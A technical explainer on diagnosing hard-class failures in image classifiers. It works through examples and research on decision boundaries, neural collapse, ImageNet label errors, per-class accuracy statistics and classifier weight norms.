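# Classifier Weights or Learned Features: Finding the Source of Hard-Class Failures in Image Recognition Networks

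## The two parts of an image classifier and the ways each can fail a class

Image classification is the task of assigning a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "ostrich", "velvet" or "screen". A standard benchmark is ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 test images across 1,000 classes. Researchers usually summarize a network's performance as the share of test images it labels correctly, which hides large differences between classes. In *Classes Are Not Equal*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, to an average accuracy of 77.8%. It correctly labelled every test image in the "ostrich" class but only 16% of those in the "screen" class.

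A shortage of training images does not explain this, because ImageNet is balanced, meaning that each class has about the same number, roughly a thousand. In long-tailed data, a few classes have many images and most have few. ImageNet-LT, a deliberately thinned version of ImageNet, has 1,280 images in its largest class and 5 in its smallest. Poor accuracy is unsurprising on a class with five images, but on a class with a thousand it needs another explanation. The labels may be wrong or incomplete. For example, a photograph of a desk can show both a keyboard and a monitor, but ImageNet gives it only one label. Otherwise the fault lies in one or both of the two parts that make up nearly every image classifier.

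### Features, logits and the training loss

By far the larger part is the backbone. It takes in the pixels and, layer by layer, computes a vector of numbers, h, which researchers call the features or the representation of the image. In ResNet-50 this vector has 2,048 entries. The final layer is the linear classifier. It holds one weight vector w_c and usually one bias number b_c for each class c, and from these it computes a score for the class, the logit:

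logit of class c = w_c · h + b_c

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, so a class has a high logit when the features point the same way as its weight vector. The network picks the class with the largest logit.

To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose a backbone produces only two features, there are only three classes, and a photograph of an office desk has the feature vector h = (2, 1).

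| Class | Weight vector | Bias | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| monitor | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 3 | 72.1% |
| screen | (0.5, 1) | 0 | 2 | 26.5% |
| ostrich | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 | 1.3% |

The last column comes from the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Here the three powers are 20.09, 7.39 and 0.37, which add up to 27.84, so "monitor" gets 20.09/27.84, or 72.1%. Softmax never changes which class comes first, but training uses its probabilities to measure error. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.33 if the photograph's label is "monitor" and 1.33 if it is "screen". Training adjusts the weights of the backbone and the classifier in small steps to reduce the average loss over all training images.

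Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, write out the direction of these adjustments, leaving out the bias as many papers do. The loss pulls an image's features towards the weight vector of the correct class, with a strength of one minus that class's probability, and pushes them away from every other weight vector, with a strength equal to that vector's class probability. If the desk photograph's label is "screen", its features are pulled towards the "screen" vector with a strength of 0.73 and pushed away from the "monitor" vector with a strength of 0.72. The "ostrich" vector has almost no effect. The weight vectors move by the same rule, towards the features of their own class and away from the rest. Since one loss trains both parts at once, each adapts to the other, and low accuracy at the end does not show which part fell short.

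Suppose the correct label is "screen", so the toy network is wrong. Lowering the bias of "monitor" from 0.5 to −1 can correct the error without changing the features. The logit of "monitor" drops to 1.5, which leaves "screen" with the highest logit, 2. This repair moves a decision boundary, the set of feature vectors at which two logits tie. The boundary between these two classes shifts from the line h₂ = h₁ + 1 to h₂ = h₁ − 2, so the photograph's feature vector is now on the "screen" side.

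But suppose that a second photograph, whose correct label is "monitor", also has the features (2, 1). The backbone has discarded whatever distinguished the two photographs, so no choice of weights and biases can label both correctly, and neither can any other rule that uses only the features.

### Three cases on a line

When a network often misclassifies images of a class, the question is how much of the error comes from a badly placed decision boundary and how much from overlap between the class's features and those of other classes. The simplest case in which both can happen has one feature and two classes, A and B, equally common in the test. The feature follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, within each class. The classifier assigns label A to values below the boundary and label B to values above it. The percentages in the table are areas under these curves, calculated for illustration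 rather than measured on a network.

| Features of A | Features of B | Boundary | A correct | B correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mean 0, s.d. 1 | mean 3, s.d. 1 | 2.5 | 99.4% | 69.1% | 84.3% |
| | | 1.5 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| mean 0, s.d. 1 | mean 1, s.d. 1 | 0.5 | 69.1% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| | | 0 | 50.0% | 84.1% | 67.1% |
| mean 0, s.d. 1 | mean 3, s.d. 2 | 1.5 | 93.3% | 77.3% | 85.3% |
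| | | 1.42 | 92.2% | 78.5% | 85.4% |
| | | 1 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

(s.d. = standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.)

With the means three units apart and equal spreads, a boundary at 2.5 leaves class B's accuracy about 30 points below class A's. Moving the boundary to 1.5 closes the gap and raises average accuracy by nine points. The features already separated the classes well enough, so the gap came from the classifier.

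Training on twenty images of A for every image of B would also produce a boundary at 2.5, because that is the best boundary for that mixture. It labels 97.9% of such a set correctly, against 93.3% for a boundary at 1.5. It becomes a problem only in a test where B is as common as A. This is how long-tailed data can spoil a classifier while leaving the features usable.

If the means are only one unit apart, the best boundary is halfway between them, at 0.5, and it classifies 69.1% of each class correctly. Moving it to 0 helps B, but A's accuracy falls to 50% and the average accuracy falls too. A and B are equally accurate at the best boundary, but in a network with many classes, both would rank as hard next to a class at 93.3%. That 24-point difference comes from the features, and only a backbone that moved the two curves apart could remove it. If some pictures of A and B are indistinguishable,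 no backbone can separate them. Statisticians call the error that remains under the best possible rule the Bayes error rate. It can be higher for the features than for the images they come from, but never lower.

The case with unequal spreads is the most awkward and probably the most realistic. Class B is as far from A as it was at the start, but its features scatter twice as widely. A boundary halfway between the means leaves B 16 points behind, yet it is nearly optimal for average accuracy. The most accurate single boundary, at about 1.42, improves the average by less than a tenth of a point. Changing the classifier alone can close the gap, but only by lowering average accuracy. A boundary at 1 makes the two classes equal, at 84.1% each, but A loses nine points while B gains seven, so the average drops by more than a point.

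A workable definition of "the classifier's share" of an accuracy gap is the part that the best classifier on the same features would remove, reported with the accuracy the other classes would lose. The definition must also specify what "best" means, because the choice can change the result. When B's features are spread twice as widely as A's, the classifier with the highest average accuracy removes a little over 2 points of the 16-point gap, while the one that makes the classes equally accurate removes all 16. Someone who reports only one of these numbers will blame the features if it is the first and the classifier if it is the second, even though both numbers come from the same two curves. When the spreads are equal and the means are three units apart, the boundary at 1.5 is best by either standard, though class A still loses six points.

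In a real network with 1,000 classes, the classifier must separate 499,500 pairs of classes using only 1,000 weight vectors and biases. Changing one class's weight vector shifts its boundaries with the 999 others, so helping a hard class may reduce accuracy on many other classes by amounts too small to notice individually. The true distribution of a network's features is also unknown, so researchers can only estimate the best classifier from a limited number of images.

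### From long-tailed to balanced data

The question of which part is at fault came out of research on long-tailed data. Researchers had proposed many ways to favour rare classes when sampling images and weighting the loss, but they mostly trained the backbone and classifier together, so it was unclear which had improved. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang, Xie and colleagues (2019) trained the two separately and found that adjusting only the classifier, on features learned in the ordinary way, was enough for strong results. Cui and colleagues (2024) concluded that the same did not hold for balanced data, and attributed the failures on ImageNet to the features.

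Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build on that answer in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*. They distinguish two sources of unequal accuracy, unequal numbers of training images and unequal spread of the features, and use balanced data in their main experiments to keep the two separate. In the example on the line, the boundary at 2.5 illustrates the effect of unequal numbers, and the widely scattered class B illustrates the effect of unequal spread. The arithmetic gave no clear answer for unequal spread, so "the features are at fault" is ambiguous. It may mean that no classifier could do better on the hard classes, or only that none could do so without doing worse on other classes.

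### Neural collapse and the equiangular frame

In one theoretical picture, the final layer treats every class identically. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks on seven balanced datasets and kept training long after the networks labeled nearly every training image correctly. During this late phase, the features of each class's training images drew together around their mean. The class means, measured from the average of all features, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another, and the classifier's weight vectors lined up with them. By the end, the networks nearly always chose the class whose mean was closest to the image's features. They named this process neural collapse.

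The arrangement that the means and weight vectors approach is a simplex equiangular tight frame, or ETF: a set of equally long vectors, one per class, in which every pair is separated by the same angle, and that angle is the largest possible. For three classes the picture is three arrows in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, like the badge on a Mercedes. For K classes the cosine of the angle between any two vectors is

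−1/(K − 1)

which gives −1/2 for three classes, the cosine of 120 degrees. A short argument shows why no wider equal angle is possible. Take K vectors of length 1 in which every pair has the cosine c, and add them all up. The squared length of the sum is K + K(K − 1)c. A squared length cannot be negative, so c cannot be lower than −1/(K − 1), and it reaches that value exactly when the vectors cancel out. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet the cosine is about −0.001 and the angle about 90.06 degrees, so "the largest possible" is barely more than a right angle. As Yang and colleagues note, the frame also needs room, at least K − 1 dimensions. The 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 are ample for 1,000 classes.

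In a fully collapsed network, all classes would have equally long weight vectors, equally crowded positions and equal scatter, and every pair of classes would be equally easy to confuse. This holds only for the training images. Features that cluster tightly for those images can scatter widely for new ones. In the 2020 experiments, a ResNet passed 99.6% accuracy on its ImageNet training images but finished with 64.45% on the test images.

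The collapse is also far from complete on ImageNet, even for the training images. Zhu and colleagues measure the ratio of the spread of each class's training features to the length of their mean. This ratio averages about 0.00075 on MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, and about 0.33 on ImageNet, more than four hundred times as large. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the difficulty of the task and partly to ordinary training practice. Engineers stop training before the late phase is complete, and they train the network on randomly altered copies of each picture, which adds variety within every class.

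## Measuring which classes are hard and checking their labels

Comparing easy and hard classes requires first deciding which classes are which. In 2024, Cui and colleagues sorted ImageNet's 1,000 classes by their ResNet-50's accuracy on each, split the list into thirds, and used the same thirds for the other networks they trained on ImageNet. For CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they sorted the classes by the accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10. For the two CLIP networks, they sorted the classes again by the smaller network's accuracy.

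| Dataset and network | Easy | Medium | Hard | Gap | Average | Best class | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 93.1 | 81.1 | 59.4 | 33.7 | 77.8 | 100 | 16 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 94.1 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 32.6 | 79.4 | 100 | 16 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 95.4 | 86.6 | 68.9 | 26.5 | 83.6 | 100 | 20 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 89.8 | 81.4 | 68.5 | 21.3 | 79.8 | 98 | 51 |
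| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 92.2 | 83.2 | 70.1 | 22.1 | 81.7 | 98 | 57 |
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50, zero-shot | 84.3 | 61.8 | 33.4 | 50.9 | 59.8 | 100 | 0 |
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-101, zero-shot | 83.6 | 63.1 | 40.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 100 | 0 |

(Accuracies in percent. The gap is easy minus hard, in percentage points.)

The researchers trained the two ImageNet ResNets for 300 passes over the training images, in batches of 256, with a learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell along a cosine curve. ViT-B is a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. It first learned to reconstruct hidden patches without labels, then trained with labels for 100 passes. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images and 100 test images per class, and the networks trained on it for 200 passes.

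CLIP learned from about 400 million pictures paired with text. In the zero-shot test, it picks the class whose name best matches the picture, without having trained on ImageNet's labels. A class can therefore score 0% just because its name describes its pictures badly, so CLIP's 51-point gap is not directly comparable with the gaps of networks trained on ImageNet.

The gap between hard and easy classes is seven points narrower for the ViT-B than for the ResNet-50, but the easy classes improved more in proportion. Their error rate fell by a third, from 6.9% to 4.6%, while that of the hard classes fell by about a quarter, from 40.6% to 31.1%. The ResNet-50 was 5.9 times as likely to misclassify an image from a hard class as one from an easy class, and the ViT-B was 6.8 times as likely.

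Results from 2026 are similar. Zhu and colleagues report gaps of 32 to 38 points for five ImageNet networks with average accuracies between 71.1% and 80.4%. A vision transformer pre-trained in the same way as the one in the table has the smallest gap. Its accuracy on hard classes averages 62.7%, compared with 68.9% in the table, but Zhu and colleagues altered the training pictures only in simple ways, such as cropping and flipping, while Cui and colleagues used stronger alterations.

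These designs all date from 2022 or earlier. For stronger models, average accuracy is easier to find than per-class results, but the average limits how large the gap can be. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports 91.3% accuracy on ImageNet's original labels for EVA-02, a large vision transformer, excluding pictures that show no ImageNet class. Even if all its errors fell in the same third of the classes, its gap could not exceed about 26 points.

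### How much of the gap chance can produce

ImageNet has only 50 test images per class. Suppose that every class had a true accuracy of exactly 78%, so that no class was harder than any other. The measured accuracies would still differ, because some classes would happen to get more difficult pictures. Their standard deviation would be

√(0.78 × 0.22 / 50) = 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points.

If we ranked these 1,000 identical classes by measured accuracy and split them into thirds, the "easy" third would beat the "hard" third by about 13 points by chance alone. In a normal distribution, the top third averages 1.09 standard deviations above the mean and the bottom third 1.09 below it. With a standard deviation of 5.9 points, the gap is 2 × 1.09 × 5.9. The best class would score around 94% and the worst around 58%.

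The ResNet-50's gap of 33.7 points is far larger than the 13 points expected from chance, and chance alone could not lower a class's accuracy from 78% to 16%. Chance still contributes to the gap, but subtracting 13 points would overstate its share, because the variances of independent sources add and the gaps they produce do not. In a rough calculation that treats the accuracies as normally distributed, a gap of 33.7 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 15.4 points among the measured accuracies. Removing the variance that comes from testing on 50 images leaves a standard deviation of 14.4 points, or a gap of about 31.5 points between the truly easiest and hardest classes. Chance therefore adds only about two points. On CIFAR-100, where 100 test images per class would produce a chance gap of about 8 points, the observed gap of 22 points is also mostly real.

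The bias comes from using the same images both to choose the groups and to score them. A class whose 50 images happen to be unusually hard is more likely to land in the hard third, and those images then lower that third's average. To remove the bias, one can rank the classes on half of the images, measure the gap on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results. If all classes were equally hard, this method would give a gap of about zero instead of 13.

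Splitting the test images leaves only 25 per class for the ranking, which makes it noisier, so more classes end up in the wrong third and the measured gap comes out too small. For the ResNet-50, the same rough calculation predicts a measured gap of about 28 points. It makes sense to report this result alongside the one from the usual method, which overestimates the gap. Anyone who trains the network themselves can do better by setting aside 50 training images per class for the ranking and keeping all 50 test images for the measurement.

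Ranking with a different network is only a partial substitute for splitting. It removes the luck specific to one network, but both networks are still tested on the same 50 pictures, and a blurred photograph is difficult for both. It also makes networks hard to compare, because the groups fit the reference network best, so any other network will tend to show a smaller gap between easy and hard classes even if its accuracies are just as unequal. The larger of the two CLIP networks is better on average, yet it does slightly worse on the classes that were easy for the smaller one and seven points better on those that were hard. The gap is therefore 43.3 points instead of 50.9, and part of that difference is probably a side effect of sorting the classes by the smaller one's accuracy.

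### Whether networks agree on the hard classes

If a class is hard because of an accident in training, another network should find different classes hard. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, tested this by comparing the class accuracies of many networks. They looked at how far each class lies above or below a network's average, and measured how well two networks agree by cosine similarity, which for such deviations is the ordinary correlation coefficient. (Their wording leaves open whether they subtracted the average before taking the cosine. But they report 0.64 for two networks on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where raw accuracies close to 100% would have given a value near 1.)

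The agreement was strong, with every pair of architectures scoring above 0.88 on ImageNet, 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and 0.93 on CIFAR-10. Changing the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay for one network on CIFAR-10 made even less difference, with all values above 0.97. Benz and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the inequality between classes comes from the dataset, and suggested that networks do badly on classes that look alike, such as "cat" and "dog".

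"Cat" also did badly in *GF-Score* (2026), where it was the least robust class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models. Robustness here means how much an image can change before the model's answer might change too. On ImageNet, the least robust class in three of five models was "viaduct", not "screen", so the worst class can depend on what one measures.

The opposing evidence comes from *Balanced Data, Imbalanced Spectra* (Kaushik, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which ranked the 1,000 ImageNet classes separately for 11 pretrained networks and compared all 55 pairs. On average, 31% of the classes differed by more than 100 places between the two networks in a pair. This disagreement is smaller than it seems. If accuracies are spread out as they are for Cui and colleagues' ResNet-50, one more correct image out of 50 moves a class in the middle of the list by about 50 places, so two images move it by about 100.

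By a similar calculation, a correlation of about 0.94 between two networks' class accuracies, well within the range that Benz and colleagues found, would make 31% of classes move by 100 places or more. If two networks had identical true accuracies on every class but failed on unrelated images, over 40% of classes would move that far. So the 31% could arise even if each class were equally hard for both networks.

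Some of the movement is still real. Kaushik and colleagues tested whether a class is recognized less accurately by the network in which its features are more spread out, and found a significant effect in 98 of 110 comparisons, more than chance would produce. Most likely, the data largely determine which classes are hardest, while the network determines part of the order, especially in the middle, where many classes have similar accuracy. A list of hard classes from one network is therefore a good guide to the hardest third in another, but not to whether a class ranks 400th or 500th.

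This agreement does not show whether the features or the linear classifier is at fault, since most of these networks have both and learn them in much the same way. A case from remote sensing suggests that the data can be responsible whatever the method. In *Ten Architectures, One Error*, Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) trained ten models, including a random forest and a support vector machine, which are not neural networks, to recognize crops and other ground cover from the spectrum of each pixel in an aerial image. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 pixels, and in the run that the researchers examined closely, 83% of the wrong answers on such shared failures confused the same two classes.

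### When the label is the problem

Wrong labels would also make networks agree on which classes are hard. Researchers score every network against the same labels, so a class with wrong labels looks hard for all of them.

ImageNet's makers searched the internet for pictures of each class and then asked people whether the class was present. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes three problems with the resulting labels. A photograph of a workbench may show a hammer, a screwdriver and a power drill but be labelled only "hammer", because that was the search term. An annotator who sees a feather boa and is asked only "is this a quill?" may well say yes, but would probably have said no if "feather boa" had also been an option. Some classes are also duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses" or "laptop" and "notebook", which nobody can tell apart from the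 pictures.

In 2024, Cui and colleagues chose "velvet", "water jug" and "screwdriver" as examples of hard classes. All three are prone to labelling problems. Velvet is a material, so a picture of it nearly always also shows a bag, a dress or some other object. Beyer and colleagues show a picture labelled "water jug" that their annotators relabelled as a water bottle, and a picture labelled "hammer" that contains a screwdriver. Cui and colleagues' easy examples were "ostrich", "macaw" and "trilobite", which usually appear alone and look like little else in the dataset.

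To repair the test labels, Beyer and colleagues collected about seven suggested labels per image from a varied set of networks and asked five people to judge each suggestion. They skipped the images on which the networks all agreed with the original label, which left 24,889 to check. The resulting label set, ImageNet-ReaL ("reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The other 3,163 images ended up with no label and are excluded from scoring. An answer counts as correct if it matches any of an image's labels.

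When Cui and colleagues scored their network this way in 2024, the accuracy of the worst class rose from 16% to 45%, while the best class stayed at 100%. So bad labels account for a large part of the most extreme failure, but a 55-point gap remains. The true gap may be even larger, because the new scoring is more lenient. A network that cannot recognize a screen is still marked correct if it names the keyboard. But the labels suggested by networks can also leave out a valid one, which would make the score too low.

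#### A ceiling for each class

Beyer and colleagues also used the new labels to estimate how well a network could do on the old ones. They considered a perfect recognizer that identifies every valid label in a picture but picks one at random because it has no information about which one ImageNet's makers chose. On a picture with four valid labels, it would be right a quarter of the time. Across the test images of "desktop computer", it would average 29.9%, because 87% of those pictures also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. Excluding closely related animal species, which human annotators often mislabel, the researchers found 253 classes for which this ceiling is below 90%.

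Yet the best networks of 2020 reached 71.1% on "desktop computer", far above the supposed ceiling, because the original labels are not random. Pictures found by searching for desktop computers tend to look different from those found by searching for keyboards, even when both objects are in both pictures, and a network can learn the difference from the training images. Low accuracy on such a class may therefore mean only that the network has not learned the patterns in ImageNet's labels, and high accuracy does not prove that it recognizes the object especially well.

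#### The relabelling of 2026

ReaL depended on networks to suggest labels. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators to label all 50,000 test images from scratch. The annotators first studied the pictures of each class and wrote down what the class contained, which often differed from what its name suggests. The class "tiger cat", for example, includes tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. They then drew a box around every object that stood out at first sight, using suggestions from several models.

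About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and 3.8% of the images show no ImageNet class. A third of the images have more than one valid label. For example, one photograph labelled "CRT screen" also has the valid labels "monitor", "computer keyboard" and "website". Cui and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 16% on the "CRT screen" class, where a model could be marked wrong for giving one of these other valid labels.

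The share of images with several labels depends heavily on the annotators' instructions. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports a share of about 16% using the ReaL labels, and cites an earlier estimate of 30% from a random sample. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, but changed the rule when annotators started finding objects only a few dozen pixels wide. Anyone who calls a class ambiguous should state the smallest object size they count.

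#### How many of a network's errors are label errors

Label errors are more common among the images that a network gets wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) combined the new annotations with the predictions of 66 networks trained on ImageNet. Excluding images on which the annotators were unsure, 11.1% of all labels are wrong. Among the images that one ResNet-50 misclassifies, about a quarter of the test set, 28% have wrong labels. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 networks misclassify, 61% have wrong labels, and another 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects.

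A wrong label is therefore the first explanation to consider for the most stubborn failures, but not for a single network's ordinary errors, since 72% of those images have a valid label. If the other 28% were spread equally across the errors in easy and hard classes, and all of them were counted as correct, the ResNet-50's gap would shrink from 33.7 points to about 24. This calculation is only an illustration, because Guo does not break the figure down by class, and label errors may be concentrated in hard classes. It is also generous to the network, because some of the answers already scored as correct match a wrong label. When Volkov and colleagues rescored EVA-02 on the corrected labels, its average accuracy rose by only 0.05 points, while GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that does not depend on ImageNet's training labels, gained 5.1.

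*When Does Dough Become a Bagel?*, a 2022 review by Vasudevan and colleagues that Guo cites, found that roughly half of the best models' remaining mistakes on ImageNet were not real mistakes. Guo took 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 networks get wrong and kept only the 444 for which both relabellings agree that the labelled class is the only one in the image. A separate set of 36 models averaged 22% accuracy on all 5,735 images and 44% on the 444, so they still got more than half of the cleanly labelled images wrong.

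The corrected labels also contain errors. ReaL and the 2026 annotations agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. With 50 images per class, they disagree on an average of seven images in each class, which is enough to change a class's score noticeably. A conclusion about a single class is safer if it holds under both sets of labels.

CIFAR-10 is a cleaner case. Guo counts a label as wrong if most people who looked at the picture chose another class, and finds this for 0.8% of the 10,000 test images, or about 80. Even if all 80 were among the 1,000 pictures of cats, they could explain at most 8 percentage points of the error on cats, so any error beyond that must have another source.

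### A procedure for one network

Start with a confidence interval for each class. The textbook interval, the accuracy plus or minus two standard errors, breaks down near 0% and 100%, where it gives a class with a perfect score no uncertainty at all. Wilson's interval avoids this. For an accuracy p on n images it runs between

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. A class with 8 correct images out of 50, like "screen", has an interval from 8% to 29%. For 39 out of 50 it runs from 65% to 87%, and for 50 out of 50 from 93% to 100%. Out of 1,000 such intervals, about 50 will miss the true value by chance. To make claims about all the classes at once, use z = 4.06 instead. The interval for "screen" then runs from 4% to 45%, still far below the average of 77.8%.

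The next step is to rank the classes on half the images and measure the gap on the other half, as described above. The classes to investigate are those in the hard third in both halves.

The next step is to look at the confusion matrix, which has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. A hard class's row shows where its images go. If most of them go to one other class with nearly the same meaning, we can merge the two and recompute the accuracy. The hard class's column shows which other images the network wrongly puts in it. A class that loses many images but receives few probably has a badly placed boundary. In the earlier example on a line, the boundary at 2.5 made class B lose 31% of its images to A and receive less than 1% of A's. If a class both loses and receives many images, it overlaps with its neighbours.

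On ImageNet, Cui and colleagues found the second pattern in 2024. Hard classes attracted the most wrongly assigned probability, and it came mainly from images of other hard classes. In long-tailed data they found the opposite, with images of all kinds drawn towards the frequent classes. They connect the two cases with a short piece of algebra. For each image, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a class's logit is the probability the network gives that class, minus one if the class is correct. When training has converged these slopes sum to zero over the training set, so

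probability given to the class on its own images + probability given to it on other images = number of images in the class.

When all classes have the same number of images, a class that receives more probability on other classes' images must receive less on its own. This follows from arithmetic and holds only for training images. It does not explain why the classes overlap. Duplicate classes such as "laptop" and "notebook" would produce the same pattern as two classes with poor features.

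The last step is therefore to go through all 50 test images of each of the ten worst classes, noting whether the label is right, whether other labels would be right too, and whether a person could identify the class. Checking only the misclassified images would make a class look worse labelled than it is, because they contain far more label errors than the rest. The check should also include some training images. Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the test images and warn that their class definitions may not fit the training set, so a network may have learned a somewhat different class from the one in the test.

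An AI model can help with a first check of the labels, but its judgments should not be final. Guo used two vision-language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to check the labels of images that networks had failed on. When both models flagged a label as wrong, it was wrong 86% of the time, but they found only 68% of the wrong labels in this set and fewer than half in randomly chosen images.

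The last step is to compute the accuracy of each of the ten classes again, using only the images with a single, correct label. A class may have only 20 or 30 of these images, so the confidence intervals will be wide. A class whose accuracy rises close to the average needs better labels, while for a class that stays far below it, the classifier and the features are worth testing.

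## Inspecting the classifier's weights: norms, biases and angles

If a class's accuracy stays far below average even on cleanly labelled images, the linear classifier is the easiest part of the network to examine, because doing so requires no images or further training. In a ResNet-50, the classifier is a table with one row per class, each containing 2,048 weights and a bias. A class can be at a disadvantage because of the length of its weight vector (the weight norm), its bias, or the angles between its weight vector and those of other classes.

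### How a longer vector or a larger bias widens a class's region

A dot product equals the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so

logit of class c = ‖w_c‖ × ‖h‖ × cos(angle between w_c and h) + b_c

where the double bars stand for length. The length of the features, ‖h‖, is the same for every class. Which class wins therefore depends on the norms, the angles and the biases.

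In a numerical example of this effect, class A has the weight vector (1, 0), class B has (0, 1), and neither has a bias. The features cannot be negative, as in a ResNet, which sets negative values to zero shortly before the classifier. All feature vectors therefore lie within the right angle between the two weight vectors, and the boundary bisects that angle at 45 degrees. The table shows two photographs whose feature vectors point 55 degrees away from A's weight vector and 35 degrees away from B's. One feature vector has length 1 and the other has length 3.

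| Classifier | Logits of A and B, length 1 | Answer | Logits of A and B, length 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal norms, no biases | 0.57 and 0.82 | B | 1.72 and 2.46 | B |
| A's vector twice as long | 1.15 and 0.82 | A | 3.44 and 2.46 | A |
| A's bias raised to 0.5 | 1.07 and 0.82 | A | 2.22 and 2.46 | B |

Doubling the length of A's weight vector turns the boundary from 45 to 63.4 degrees, so the classifier assigns about 70% of the possible directions to A instead of half. The bias shifts the boundary without turning it, which matters much more for short feature vectors than for long ones. A longer weight vector raises a class's logit where its dot product with the features is positive and lowers it where the product is negative.

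The effect of a bias also depends on the pair of classes. Raising the bias of class i by β moves its boundary with class j by β/‖w_i − w_j‖. When the weight vectors are similar, ‖w_i − w_j‖ is small, so the same increase moves the boundary further between classes that look alike than between dissimilar ones such as ostrich and screen.

Liu and Liu (2021), in *Investigate the Essence of Long-Tailed Recognition from a Unified Perspective*, derived a similar dependence for unequal class sizes. They assumed that the features of two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread σ and with means a distance d apart. The best boundary for the training mixture then misses the midpoint by

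(σ²/d) × ln(ratio of the class sizes).

With twenty images of A for every image of B, a spread of 1 and means three units apart, the formula gives a shift of 1.0, which moves the boundary from 1.5 to 2.5 in the earlier example on a line. If the means are only one unit apart, the shift is 3.0, and the boundary moves so far toward B's side that fewer than 1% of B's images are classified correctly. The same imbalance therefore does much more harm to a class that closely resembles a common one than to a distinctive class.

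In this idealized case, class size changes only the bias, by ln 20 (about 3). The next measurements show that real networks behave differently, but the example is a reason to check biases as well as norms.

### Weight norms on long-tailed and balanced data

In 2024, Cui and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-LT with the two-stage method of Kang and colleagues. After the first stage, which uses ordinary sampling, more frequent classes had larger weight norms and higher accuracy. A plausible reason for the larger norms is that every image pulls its own class's weight vector towards its features, and the largest class has 256 times as many images as the smallest. When the second stage retrained the classifier with balanced sampling, the norms became more even and accuracy on the rare classes improved.

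A 2024 paper found that a ResNet-50 trained on the full, balanced ImageNet had nearly equal weight norms across classes, even though class accuracy ranged from 16% to 100%. A 2026 plot by Zhu and colleagues, also for a ResNet-50, shows the same pattern, and their theory relies on it by setting one upper limit on the norm for all classes. The two papers share three authors, so the second result is not an independent replication, but anyone with a pretrained network can repeat the measurement in a minute.

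Weight norms that are roughly equal across classes rule out the simplest explanation, that the classifier favours easy classes in the way it favours frequent ones. This is a modest result, because balanced data have no differences in class size that could make the norms unequal. Equal norms are also not necessarily best for the hard classes. As in the example on a line with unequal spreads, a boundary that favours neither class can still misclassify more of the more scattered one.

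Differences in norm can also matter even when they are too small to notice on a plot. Suppose a class has a logit of 15 on some image (an invented number). If its weight vector were 5% longer, the logit would rise by 0.75, which would more than double the class's odds against any rival. That 5% would be hard to see on an axis running from 0.5 to 2. It is safer to compute the rank correlation between norm and per-class accuracy, and then to do the same for the biases, which Cui and colleagues left out of their diagnosis.

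### Minority collapse

In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) predicted that under strong class imbalance the weight vectors of rare classes move closer together until they coincide, and then found this in real networks. This behavior made the angles between weight vectors a suspected cause of hard-class failures.

Their prediction came from a simplified network that keeps the linear classifier but removes the backbone. The feature vector of each training image can be chosen freely, provided that the average squared length of the features stays under one limit and that of the weight vectors under another. The limits stand in for weight decay, which shrinks all weights by a small fraction at every training step. Finding the weights and features that give the lowest cross-entropy loss is then a geometric problem.

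For balanced data, Fang and colleagues proved that the solution is the simplex equiangular tight frame. For imbalanced data, they considered common classes, each with the same large number of images, and rare classes, each with the same small number. They rewrote the problem in terms of the dot products among class means and weight vectors, which gave them a convex problem that a computer can solve reliably. In the numerical solutions, the angles between the rare classes' weight vectors shrink as the ratio of the class sizes grows. The angles reach zero at a finite ratio, where all the rare classes share a single weight vector. They called this minority collapse. Their theorem is slightly weaker, proving only that the differences between these vectors vanish as the ratio goes to infinity.

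The rare classes' vectors merge because each image counts equally in the loss and the total length of the vectors is limited. With seven common classes of 5,000 images and three rare classes of 5 images, the rare classes supply 15 of 35,015 images, or 0.04%. A tiny improvement on the common classes therefore lowers the loss more than telling the rare ones apart could. Merging the rare vectors also lets the others spread farther apart, since the angles are 96.4 degrees in a frame of ten equally long vectors and 98.2 degrees in a frame of eight. After the merger, the rare classes get identical logits for every image, so the network cannot distinguish them even on its own training images.

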